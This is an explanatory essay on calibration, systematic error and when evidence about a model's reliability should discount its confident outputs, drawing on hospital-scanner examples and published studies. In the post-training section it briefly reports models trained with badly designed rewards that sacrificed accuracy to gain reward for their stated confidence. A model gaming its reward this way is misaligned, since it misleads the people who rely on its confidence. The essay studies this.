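# When evidence of systematic error should override a learned model's confident outputs

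## Confidence, reliability and systematic error

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Classifiers that look for tumours in medical images are learned models, and so are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Many learned models give each output a probability of being right. People who rely on such a model usually also know something about how often it was right in tests or past use. This record is the model's apparent reliability.

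A model with an excellent record may give an answer at 99% confidence when the user has some reason to think it errs on cases of that kind. The user must decide how much that reason should count against the model's stated confidence and its record. The question belongs partly to statistics and partly to the philosophy of knowledge, where it concerns deferring to a source of doubtful reliability.

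### What a model puts out

A typical classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and computes a score for each possible label. The scores add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score, which serves as its confidence. Similarly, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes long answers improbable regardless of their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

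An LLM can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). That number is generated text and may not match the computed confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be trustworthy when the other is not, and that users normally see only the stated one.

The computed number also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open LLMs on four sets of questions and measured the token probability of each unchanged answer after different preceding texts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce that wording, and reading it as the probability of being right is an assumption that needs testing.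 So "the model is 99% confident" is an incomplete report without saying which number it refers to and how it was obtained.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches that share at every level, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right, for example. A model can be calibrated without being very good. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

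That model cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has zero calibration error but does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

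The two properties also require different repairs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests of four LLMs, stated confidence differed from true accuracy by 0.16 to 0.27 on average. Refitting the scale so that each stated level maps to the accuracy observed at that level reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC before refitting was 0.53 to 0.60, barely better than chance, and this kind of refitting cannot improve it because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

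Users often have neither figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. This omission matters because, as Wang and colleagues observe, reasoning models often remain overconfident in their wrong answers.

### Errors with a pattern

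Measurement science distinguishes systematic error from random error, and the distinction applies to models with some adjustment. The JCGM, the international committee that standardises measurement terms, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error. The JCGM defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, and it is generally assumed to average out to zero. Anyone who knows the size of a systematic error can correct for it, even if its cause is unknown.

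The adjustment concerns repetition. Many classifiers give the same output every time they run on the same image, so on a single case any error at all would count as constant. With a learned model, what can usefully repeat is the kind of case. An error is systematic, then, if a describable feature of the case predicts it and the model's confidence does not reflect it. In symbols, a feature *g* exists such that

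P(wrong, given confidence *c* and feature *g*) is well above 1 − *c*.

A confidence of 99% implies an error rate, 1 − *c*, of one in a hundred. Errors are systematic when they are much more common than that in a subgroup, which is a set of cases that share a feature such as the scanner used. Errors that aren't linked to any such feature are random.

The feature must be describable before the right answers are known. Otherwise "cases the model got wrong" would qualify, and every imperfect model would make systematic errors by definition. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days, eight of which turn out rainy. The forecast looks bad if only the two dry days are considered. But nobody could have told those days from the others beforehand,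 so a better reading of the data would not have improved the forecast.

The definition also compares errors with the model's confidence, not with the average case. In related research on "error slices", *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a coherent subgroup whose expected loss exceeds that of the whole population by some margin, regardless of the model's confidence. A model that is right on 70% of blurred images, reports 70% confidence on them and does better elsewhere could have an error slice there, but its confidence would not mislead anyone. On how much counts as "well above", *Domino* (2022), an early formal treatment that looked for subgroups a domain expert would recognise, left the margin to the application. That seems right, because a gap that is harmless in sorting holiday photographs may be intolerable in a clinic.

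### The new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that labels each image as showing a certain disease or not. It has given 10,000 outputs at 99% confidence, and follow-up shows that 100 of them were wrong, which is perfect calibration. Then somebody sorts the outputs by the machine that took each image.

| Scanner | Outputs at 99% confidence | Wrong | Share wrong | Errors that 99% confidence implies |
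|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9,800 | 50 | 0.5% | 98 |
| New | 200 | 50 | 25% | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 |

The model makes 48 fewer errors than its confidence implies on images from the old scanners and 48 more on images from the new one, so the differences cancel in the total. Its 99% confidence is slightly too low for the 98% of images that come from the old scanners and far too high for the 2% that come from the new one.

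An ordinary audit could easily miss this. A random sample of 500 outputs would contain about ten from the new scanner, two or three of them wrong, along with two or three wrong ones from the old scanners. That is about five errors in 500, or 1%, which is consistent with the model's 99% confidence. Ranking the outputs by confidence wouldn't help either, since they all have the same confidence. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.0099, and replacing 99% with the correct figure for each scanner would lower it only to 0.0087.

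A calibrated model can give the same confidence score to cases whose true probabilities differ. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error grouping loss. In their example, a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 is given to two groups of patients, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which 20% do. They also found grouping loss in existing image and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

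Measured cases show much the same pattern as the invented one. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a score for whether an LLM's answer is right, after correcting it topic by topic. Among answers on computer security that scored 70–80%, mean confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest, although confidence was nearly the same in both groups.

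In the study most similar to the scanner example, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss breast-screening programme. The images came from three makes of machine, and a Philips device had taken 25% of them. With a single cut-off score for all machines, the AI failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that screening had found, and 12 of the 16 were on Philips images. Screening-detected cancers on that device had a median score of 28 out of 100, against 75 and 74 on the others. There were only 35 cancers on the Philips device, and Blum and colleagues report the drop in sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) as not statistically significant, but chance is a very poor explanation for the shift in scores (p < 0.001).

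### Calibration within subgroups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, a formal requirement that would reveal the error on the new scanner. A model is multicalibrated with respect to a family of subgroups if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, on every subgroup, including those that overlap. If the family includes images taken on the new scanner, a model that is 99% confident but 75% accurate on those images fails the requirement.

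It fails if the tolerance is tight enough. Fedorova and colleagues set the permitted squared gap at a constant α divided by the subgroup's share of all cases, so rare subgroups get more slack. For the new scanner, the squared gap is 0.24², or 0.0576, and the share is 0.02. An α of 0.001 sets the limit at 0.05, so the test catches the problem, whereas an α of 0.002 sets it at 0.1, so the test misses it. Some slack is reasonable because small subgroups yield noisy estimates, but it can let a large error for patients in the new scanner go undetected.

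The larger limitation is the choice of subgroups. Calibration in every possible subgroup would include each single case and so require perfect predictions, which no small sample of data can deliver. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only in subgroups that can be efficiently identified from the available data. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, think that having to specify subgroups by hand is one reason industry was slow to adopt the idea. Their method, which Meta runs on hundreds of models, needs only a list of features and searches for the miscalibrated regions itself. Someone must still have recorded which scanner took the image and included that feature in the list.

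### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Learning that an image came from the new scanner should lower a user's trust in the output, and the user can calculate by how much with Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 1% chance of error is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For example, *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3. Multiplying the odds before the observation by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

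For the scanner, the two hypotheses are that a given output is wrong and that it is right. The new scanner accounts for 50 of the 100 wrong outputs, a probability of 0.5, and 150 of the 9,900 right ones, a probability of about 0.015, so the likelihood ratio is 33. Multiplying the prior odds of error, 1 to 99, by 33 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of error. This only confirms the figure in the table, which came from counting, but the calculation is useful when the counts are unavailable and the user must estimate the ratio from weaker evidence.

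### Discounting, checking and overriding

A 25% chance of error does not by itself determine what to do. Discounting an output is a change of belief, in which the user gives it a lower probability of being right than the model reports, in this case 75% instead of 99%. Checking an output means verifying it by other means before acting, for instance by having a radiologist read the image, which takes time. Overriding an output means acting on something else instead.

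Evidence of systematic error can be a strong reason to discount a model's confidence but a poor reason to override its output. The hospital's classifier has only two labels, so a doctor who distrusted the new scanner and always chose the opposite label would be wrong three times in four, compared with one time in four for a doctor who followed the model. Whether a label is worth checking depends on how much a wrong one would harm the patient.

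In the Swiss programme, Blum and colleagues first tried to correct the error by lowering the cut-off for the Philips device from 23 to 16. This raised the share of cancers imaged on that device that the AI flagged from 65.7% to 77.1%. They still judged the AI's performance on the device poor, and named withdrawing the AI from certain devices as a possible remedy.

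## Why a model can stay confident while it is wrong

When the hospital's classifier labeled images from the new scanner with 99% confidence, it was wrong a quarter of the time. An ordinary classifier has no separate step that checks whether an image is familiar. It computes its confidence in the same calculation as its label, so a feature that leads it to the wrong label often raises its confidence too.

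### Training on familiar data

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce a loss, which measures how bad its outputs on the training examples are. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss on a correctly labeled image is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%. So more confidence lowers the loss even when the network already labels every training image correctly. Images from a scanner that the hospital had not yet bought contribute nothing to the loss, so training does nothing to lower the network's confidence on them.

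Training data can also tie a label to the wrong feature even when every label is correct. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart came from a front-to-back exposure and every normal one from a back-to-front exposure. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pairing. When the researchers swapped the pairing, accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. Unselected data would rarely contain such a perfect link, but a weaker one could mislead a hospital in the same way, because validation images from the same source would share the flaw, and so would any calibration test that used them.

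### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that one common family of networks gives high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the raw score for every label is a linear function of the input.

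Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point the scaled input stays in one region for good, and from there the gap between the two highest raw scores grows steadily with α. The network turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With two labels, this makes the confidence

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

If the gap is 0.5α, for example, confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Confidence tends to 100% for almost every starting input if no two labels have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't remove the problem, because halving the gap only doubles the distance at which confidence reaches a given level.

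The theorem does not directly apply to the hospital's classifier, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale an image up forever. But the reason behind the theorem still applies. The raw scores depend on where an input lies relative to the boundaries between labels, without accounting for how far the input is from the training data.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a network that scores inputs by their closeness to training examples gives all labels nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the data. They reduced the confidence of ordinary networks by adding noise images to the training set and penalising confidence on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence. These remedies target inputs very unlike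 the training data, so they may not help with images from a new scanner, which may still look much like those from the old ones.

### Post-training of language models

An LLM first learns to predict text. Developers then post-train it on example dialogues, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good answers. Post-training tends to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six open models before and after post-training. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1.

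In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after post-training. They counted the wrong answers with a computed confidence of at least 0.95. Each model made between 38 and 104 such errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards. Confident right answers became more common too, but the share of answers at 0.95 or above that were wrong still rose, from 2.6% to 3.9% before post-training, which is about what that confidence implies, to between 10.5% and 25.6% afterwards. Overall accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a gain in accuracy instead, perhaps because recalling a name is a different task from choosing among four options, but both studies found worse calibration.

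Huang and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the mathematics of preference training. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains the model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Let *m* be the margin by which training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The loss is −ln σ(β*m*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β is a positive constant. Its slope, −βσ(−β*m*), is negative for every finite *m*, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, whether or not anything the model has learned supports the answer.

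The slope also shrinks quickly as the margin grows, so the length of training matters. Huang and colleagues capped the margin and retrained one model. After one pass through the data, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591, but after eight passes it reduced them by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559. Unlimited margins therefore seem to explain the damage from prolonged training better than they explain the full increase of tenfold or more.

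Reward-based training doesn't have to have this effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes rewards that train accuracy and stated confidence together. When the rewards were badly designed, models sacrificed accuracy to gain reward for their confidence, mostly on harder questions.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on things that have no bearing on whether its answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence.

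### How far confidence follows accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis registered in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

In one of the sets, models must guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, then give the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the averages were 80.5% stated and 92.0% true. Confidence changed in the right direction but not by enough, even though the difficulty was clear from the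 question. An unfamiliar scanner makes images harder without any such clue, so there is less reason to expect confidence to fall. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this set. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others.

Models also differ widely in newer tests. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103, slightly ahead of the one human tester at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

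The comparison with the human favors the models less than it appears to, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the human 70.5%. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the human 0.208. The human therefore gained more from knowing which answers to doubt than Gemini did.

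Removing evidence tests more directly whether a model's confidence depends on the evidence it has. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only six. Median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, but confidence must have fallen on some questions, because a cut-off that accepted 63.7% of answers on the full evidence accepted only 53.7% on the reduced evidence. About 9% of the accepted answers were wrong in each case. Ortiz's conclusion that the model does not know when it doesn't know therefore seems too strong.

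### When confidence counts as evidence

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. The models worked as agents, searching the files with software tools. When they could search the whole collection, they stated a confidence of 80 or above for 120 (72%) of the 167 answers that were marked wrong and included a numerical confidence. However, the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and a provisional regrading lowers the share to about 50%.

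High confidence is evidence that an answer is right only if a model states it more often for right answers than for wrong ones, so neither percentage is enough on its own. The likelihood ratio divides the share of right answers that have high confidence by the share of wrong answers that do. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, of which 102 were right and 21 wrong by the original grading. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and a confidence of at least 90 gave no information about whether an answer was right. Claude Fable 5, searching the whole collection, stated at least 90 for 72 of its 95 right answers and 9 of its 23 wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio was 0.76 divided by 0.39, or about 1.9, which is weak evidence that an answer is right.

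A model's confidence in an output is not evidence against error if it would have been just as high had the output been wrong. Suppose the new scanner has produced 400 outputs, 300 right and 100 wrong, and that 150 of the right outputs and 50 of the wrong ones have 99% confidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1, so the odds of error at 99% confidence are 1 to 3, the same as for all the scanner's outputs. If only five of the 100 wrong outputs had reached 99%, the ratio would have been 10 in favour of a right output, and the chance of error at that confidence would have been about 3%.

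The ratio has to come from the cases in dispute, because confidence may separate right from wrong labels very well on the old scanners and not at all on the new one. An AUROC computed over all images would mostly reflect the old scanners. The model's good overall calibration adds no further evidence. The calculation for the new scanner already started from the 1% error rate at 99% confidence, so citing that confidence again would count the same evidence twice.

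### Rescaling confidence

A model's confidence can be much too high and still be useful if it ranks outputs correctly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model then worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks, and its solutions passed a computer proof checker. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it solved 9 of the 87, or 0.103. Its stated probabilities still distinguished solved from unsolved problems much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714.

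| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

These are forecasts of success before an attempt, which differ from confidence in a finished answer. The model also chose the problems, and a list selected for high estimates tends to contain overestimates. The estimates in this table are still useful to a mathematician. The stated probability was at least 0.80 for 3 of the 9 solved problems and 6 of the 78 unsolved ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. An estimate that high raises the odds of success from 9:78 to 1:2. A sensible reading of "at least 80%" is therefore about one in three, though this figure is tentative because it rests on three successes.

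This kind of rescaling needs known outcomes from similar cases, and it can leave in place errors that all lean in one direction. It also fails when a model's confidence doesn't rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly at a mean confidence of 88%, whereas Claude Fable 5 matched 94% at 67%. In five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, and in some it went with fewer. Lee used only three texts, chosen to contradict a stereotype, so the study doesn't show how common this is, but it is a clear example of a describable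 feature, formal prose, misleading models without lowering their confidence.

### Repeating the question

When an LLM's confidence is uninformative, agreement among repeated answers can often help a user judge whether an answer is right. Repeated answers can differ because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. Rerunning a classifier that always gives the same output for the same image adds no information. In tests of a language model that runs on Apple devices, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that agreement among five samples separated right from wrong answers better than any signal from a single run. On factual questions, the AUROC for agreement was 0.194 higher than for the best single-run signal.

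That result averages over all errors, but systematic errors are the ones most likely to repeat. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer and separated out the errors that every sample repeated. A standard measure of disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that repeated. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more.

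Huang and colleagues resampled their post-trained models' confident errors ten times and found that 68.4% persisted. Even if every confident right answer also persisted, seeing an answer persist through ten more runs would multiply the odds that it is right by only about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.684).

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer, but its wrong answers to a given question are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models on five sets of questions, switching reasoning on and off without changing the models' weights. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. Reasoning was still useful, because it cut the share of questions that the model got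 wrong at least about half the time by a factor of 2.7. Weighting votes among a model's answers by confidence did not help, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably beat a simple majority vote.

Consistency may even be a bad sign when a user is choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, after allowing for general medical knowledge, models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would lead to mistakes.

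Stable training doesn't show that a model is right either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM on mathematics problems after multiplying the correct answers by 1.25 wherever the question mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss fell smoothly from 0.237 to 0.007, which would usually suggest that learning had gone well. But accuracy on the affected questions fell from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77% to about 70%.

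Evidence did correct an established error when it came from the place where the error lay. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let a program search a simulated landscape for the best region, and in 19 runs it settled on the wrong one. Ten additional observations at random locations corrected none of the runs. A single observation from around the better region corrected 13, and five corrected all 19. The researchers knew the right answer and which judgement to test, and they do not offer a way to find errors that nobody suspects. The hospital does suspect an error, however, and it would learn more from a few images from the new scanner with independently confirmed diagnoses than from thousands from the old scanners.

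## Evidence against the answer and evidence against the model

A doctor might distrust the classifier's "disease" label for a patient because a biopsy came back negative, which is evidence about the patient. The doctor might also distrust it because the image came from the new scanner, where a quarter of the classifier's 99% confident outputs are wrong. That is evidence about the classifier, and the patient may still be ill.

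### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock studied reasonable conclusions that a person may have to withdraw after learning more. Trusting a model because of its record fits a pattern he calls the statistical syllogism: this is an A, an A is very probably a B, so this is a B. Here the As are outputs at 99% confidence and the Bs are right answers.

Rebutting evidence is a reason to think a conclusion is false, while undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the premises support it. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance then says that Herbert is incompetent. The remark removes the reason to believe Herbert, but it isn't a reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

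Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, apply the distinction to algorithms. Suppose a classifier labels a video clip "cat". If a separate program detects barking on the soundtrack, that is rebutting evidence. If a map of the pixels that most influenced the label shows mainly grass, that is undercutting evidence, since the clip may still show a cat.

They also give formal definitions, which they take from the philosopher Kotzen. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the answer is true, *E* the model's output and *D* the new evidence. *D* is rebutting if it lowers the probability of *H* both with the output and without it:

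P(*H* given *E* and *D*) < P(*H* given *E*), and P(*H* given *D*) < P(*H*).

*D* is undercutting if it reduces how strongly *E* supports *H*. Kotzen measures that support by the logarithm of the output's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the classifier is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. On the old scanners it is right 99.5% of the time, so a "disease" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.995 divided by 0.005, or 199. On the new scanner it is right 75% of the time, so the ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. Someone who learns which scanner was used, but not what the label was, has no new reason to think the patient ill or healthy, so which scanner was used is purely undercutting evidence. It would also be rebutting evidence if the hospital used the new scanner mostly to screen healthy people, because a patient imaged on it would be less likely to be ill even before the label was considered.

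### The Dutch tax case

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm to score benefit applications for fraud risk. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that the officials who decided whom to investigate saw only whether the system had flagged an application as suspicious, because managers had deliberately withheld all other information. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using dual nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair helped bring down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

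Both kinds of evidence could have reached the officials. The agency had introduced its checks to stop fraud like that of Bulgarian criminals who registered people at fake Dutch addresses. Many people who worked with the system knew that the criminals had since changed their methods, which undercut any flag based on the old pattern. Other records could have rebutted a flag by showing that the applicant really had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years, which is a positive reason to think the applicant honest.

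Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also propose running the algorithm again with only the applicant's nationality changed. If the flag disappears, they count this as rebutting evidence. They are right only if the altered run is a reliable assessment of the applicant's other details. By itself, the flag's dependence on nationality is undercutting evidence, because it gives no information about whether this applicant cheated. An official who knew only about this dependence should have treated the applicant as if they had never been scored.

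### What remains without the model

Undercutting evidence takes users back towards what they knew before they saw the output. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, derives this for any instrument with two possible readings. Let *p* be the probability of disease before the output and *r* the probability that the model is right, whether the patient is ill or healthy. After a "disease" label, the probability of disease is

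*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

If the model is no better than chance, *r* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *p*. In the table below, the doctor's starting probability comes from symptoms and medical history, which the classifier has not used.

| Probability of disease before the label | After a "disease" label, model right 99.5% of the time | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
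|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.0% | 42.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 75.0% | 50% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 80% |

For the patient who started at 20%, even the discredited "disease" label from the new scanner raises the probability of disease to 43%. Disease is still less likely than not, so the doctor may reasonably lean towards "healthy", but because of the symptoms, not the scanner.

Evidence about the model supports the opposite answer only if the model does worse than chance. For example, the network that learned to link enlarged hearts with one direction of X-ray exposure was right only about 40% of the time once the researchers swapped the pairing. With *r* at 0.4, a "disease" label lowers the probability of disease from 50% to 40%. But to reverse a label, a user needs to know that the model is wrong more often than right on such cases, which is a much stronger claim than saying it is unreliable.

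Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. People who learn that they are incompetent to assess their evidence for a claim have gained no evidence against the claim itself, so they should withhold judgement. Schoenfield points out that someone who was 80% confident before consulting a useless instrument should go back to 80%, so withholding judgement should not be translated as a probability of 50%. A doctor who withholds judgement about a disease must still decide whether to treat the patient, test them or send them home.

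### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the attack was real. The system followed rules that programmers had written, so it was not a learned model, but Petrov faced much the same problem as a user given a confident output. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the satellite to report a launch.

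Petrov had reasons to doubt that an attack was under way and reasons to distrust the system that reported it. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), he recalled having heard many times that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. Ground radar also showed nothing. He distrusted the system because the Soviet Union had rushed it into service and it was still "raw". He also told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because it had supposedly passed 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that this was possible.

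The radar's silence was weak evidence against an attack, because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing for the first few minutes of a real attack either. Petrov decided in about five minutes, and for most of that time silence was nearly as probable with an attack as without one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

The number of missiles was better evidence, but it counted more against a planned first strike than against a launch, since five missiles might have been fired by accident. The low number was also luck. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Petrov would then have lost his best reason to doubt the attack, though his reasons to doubt the system would have been just as good.

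Petrov later put his confidence at 50/50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). If he had not trusted the system at all, his estimate should have stayed at the probability of an attack that night before the alarm, which was surely far lower. To use invented numbers, suppose that probability was 1 in 100,000 and the alarm was 1,000 times more probable with an attack than without one. The probability of an attack after the alarm would then have been about 1%, or about 1 in 10,000 if doubts about the system cut the ratio to 10. In general, a rare event remains improbable after an alarm unless false alarms are even rarer.

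Petrov's choice may also have mattered less than people commonly believe. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the same reporters that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar to confirm an attack before retaliating. Waiting would have been a check, since a few more minutes without a radar detection would have been strong evidence against an attack.

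### The argument for discounting

The case for discounting a confident output when the evidence is purely undercutting has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The user's only ground for the answer is the model's record.
2. The evidence shows that the record does not hold for this kind of case.
3. So the user's ground for the answer lapses.

The Dutch officials had no reason to believe the system's answers except the system itself. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call this epistemic dependence, which increases with how hard it is for users to verify outputs independently. A doctor can also consider the patient's symptoms, and a mathematician who has verified a model's proof with a proof checker no longer needs the model's track record at all. Evidence against the model doesn't weaken these other reasons if they are independent of it. But a radiologist who agrees with a model's label after seeing it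 may have been influenced by it, and sources that tend to make the same errors add less support than they appear to.

The claim that the record doesn't hold is usually too strong. On the new scanner the classifier is still right three times in four, so its label is still a reason to believe the answer, though a weaker one than before. "Lapses" is accurate only if the model does no better than chance. Otherwise, the user's confidence should fall to the level that the model's record on such cases supports.

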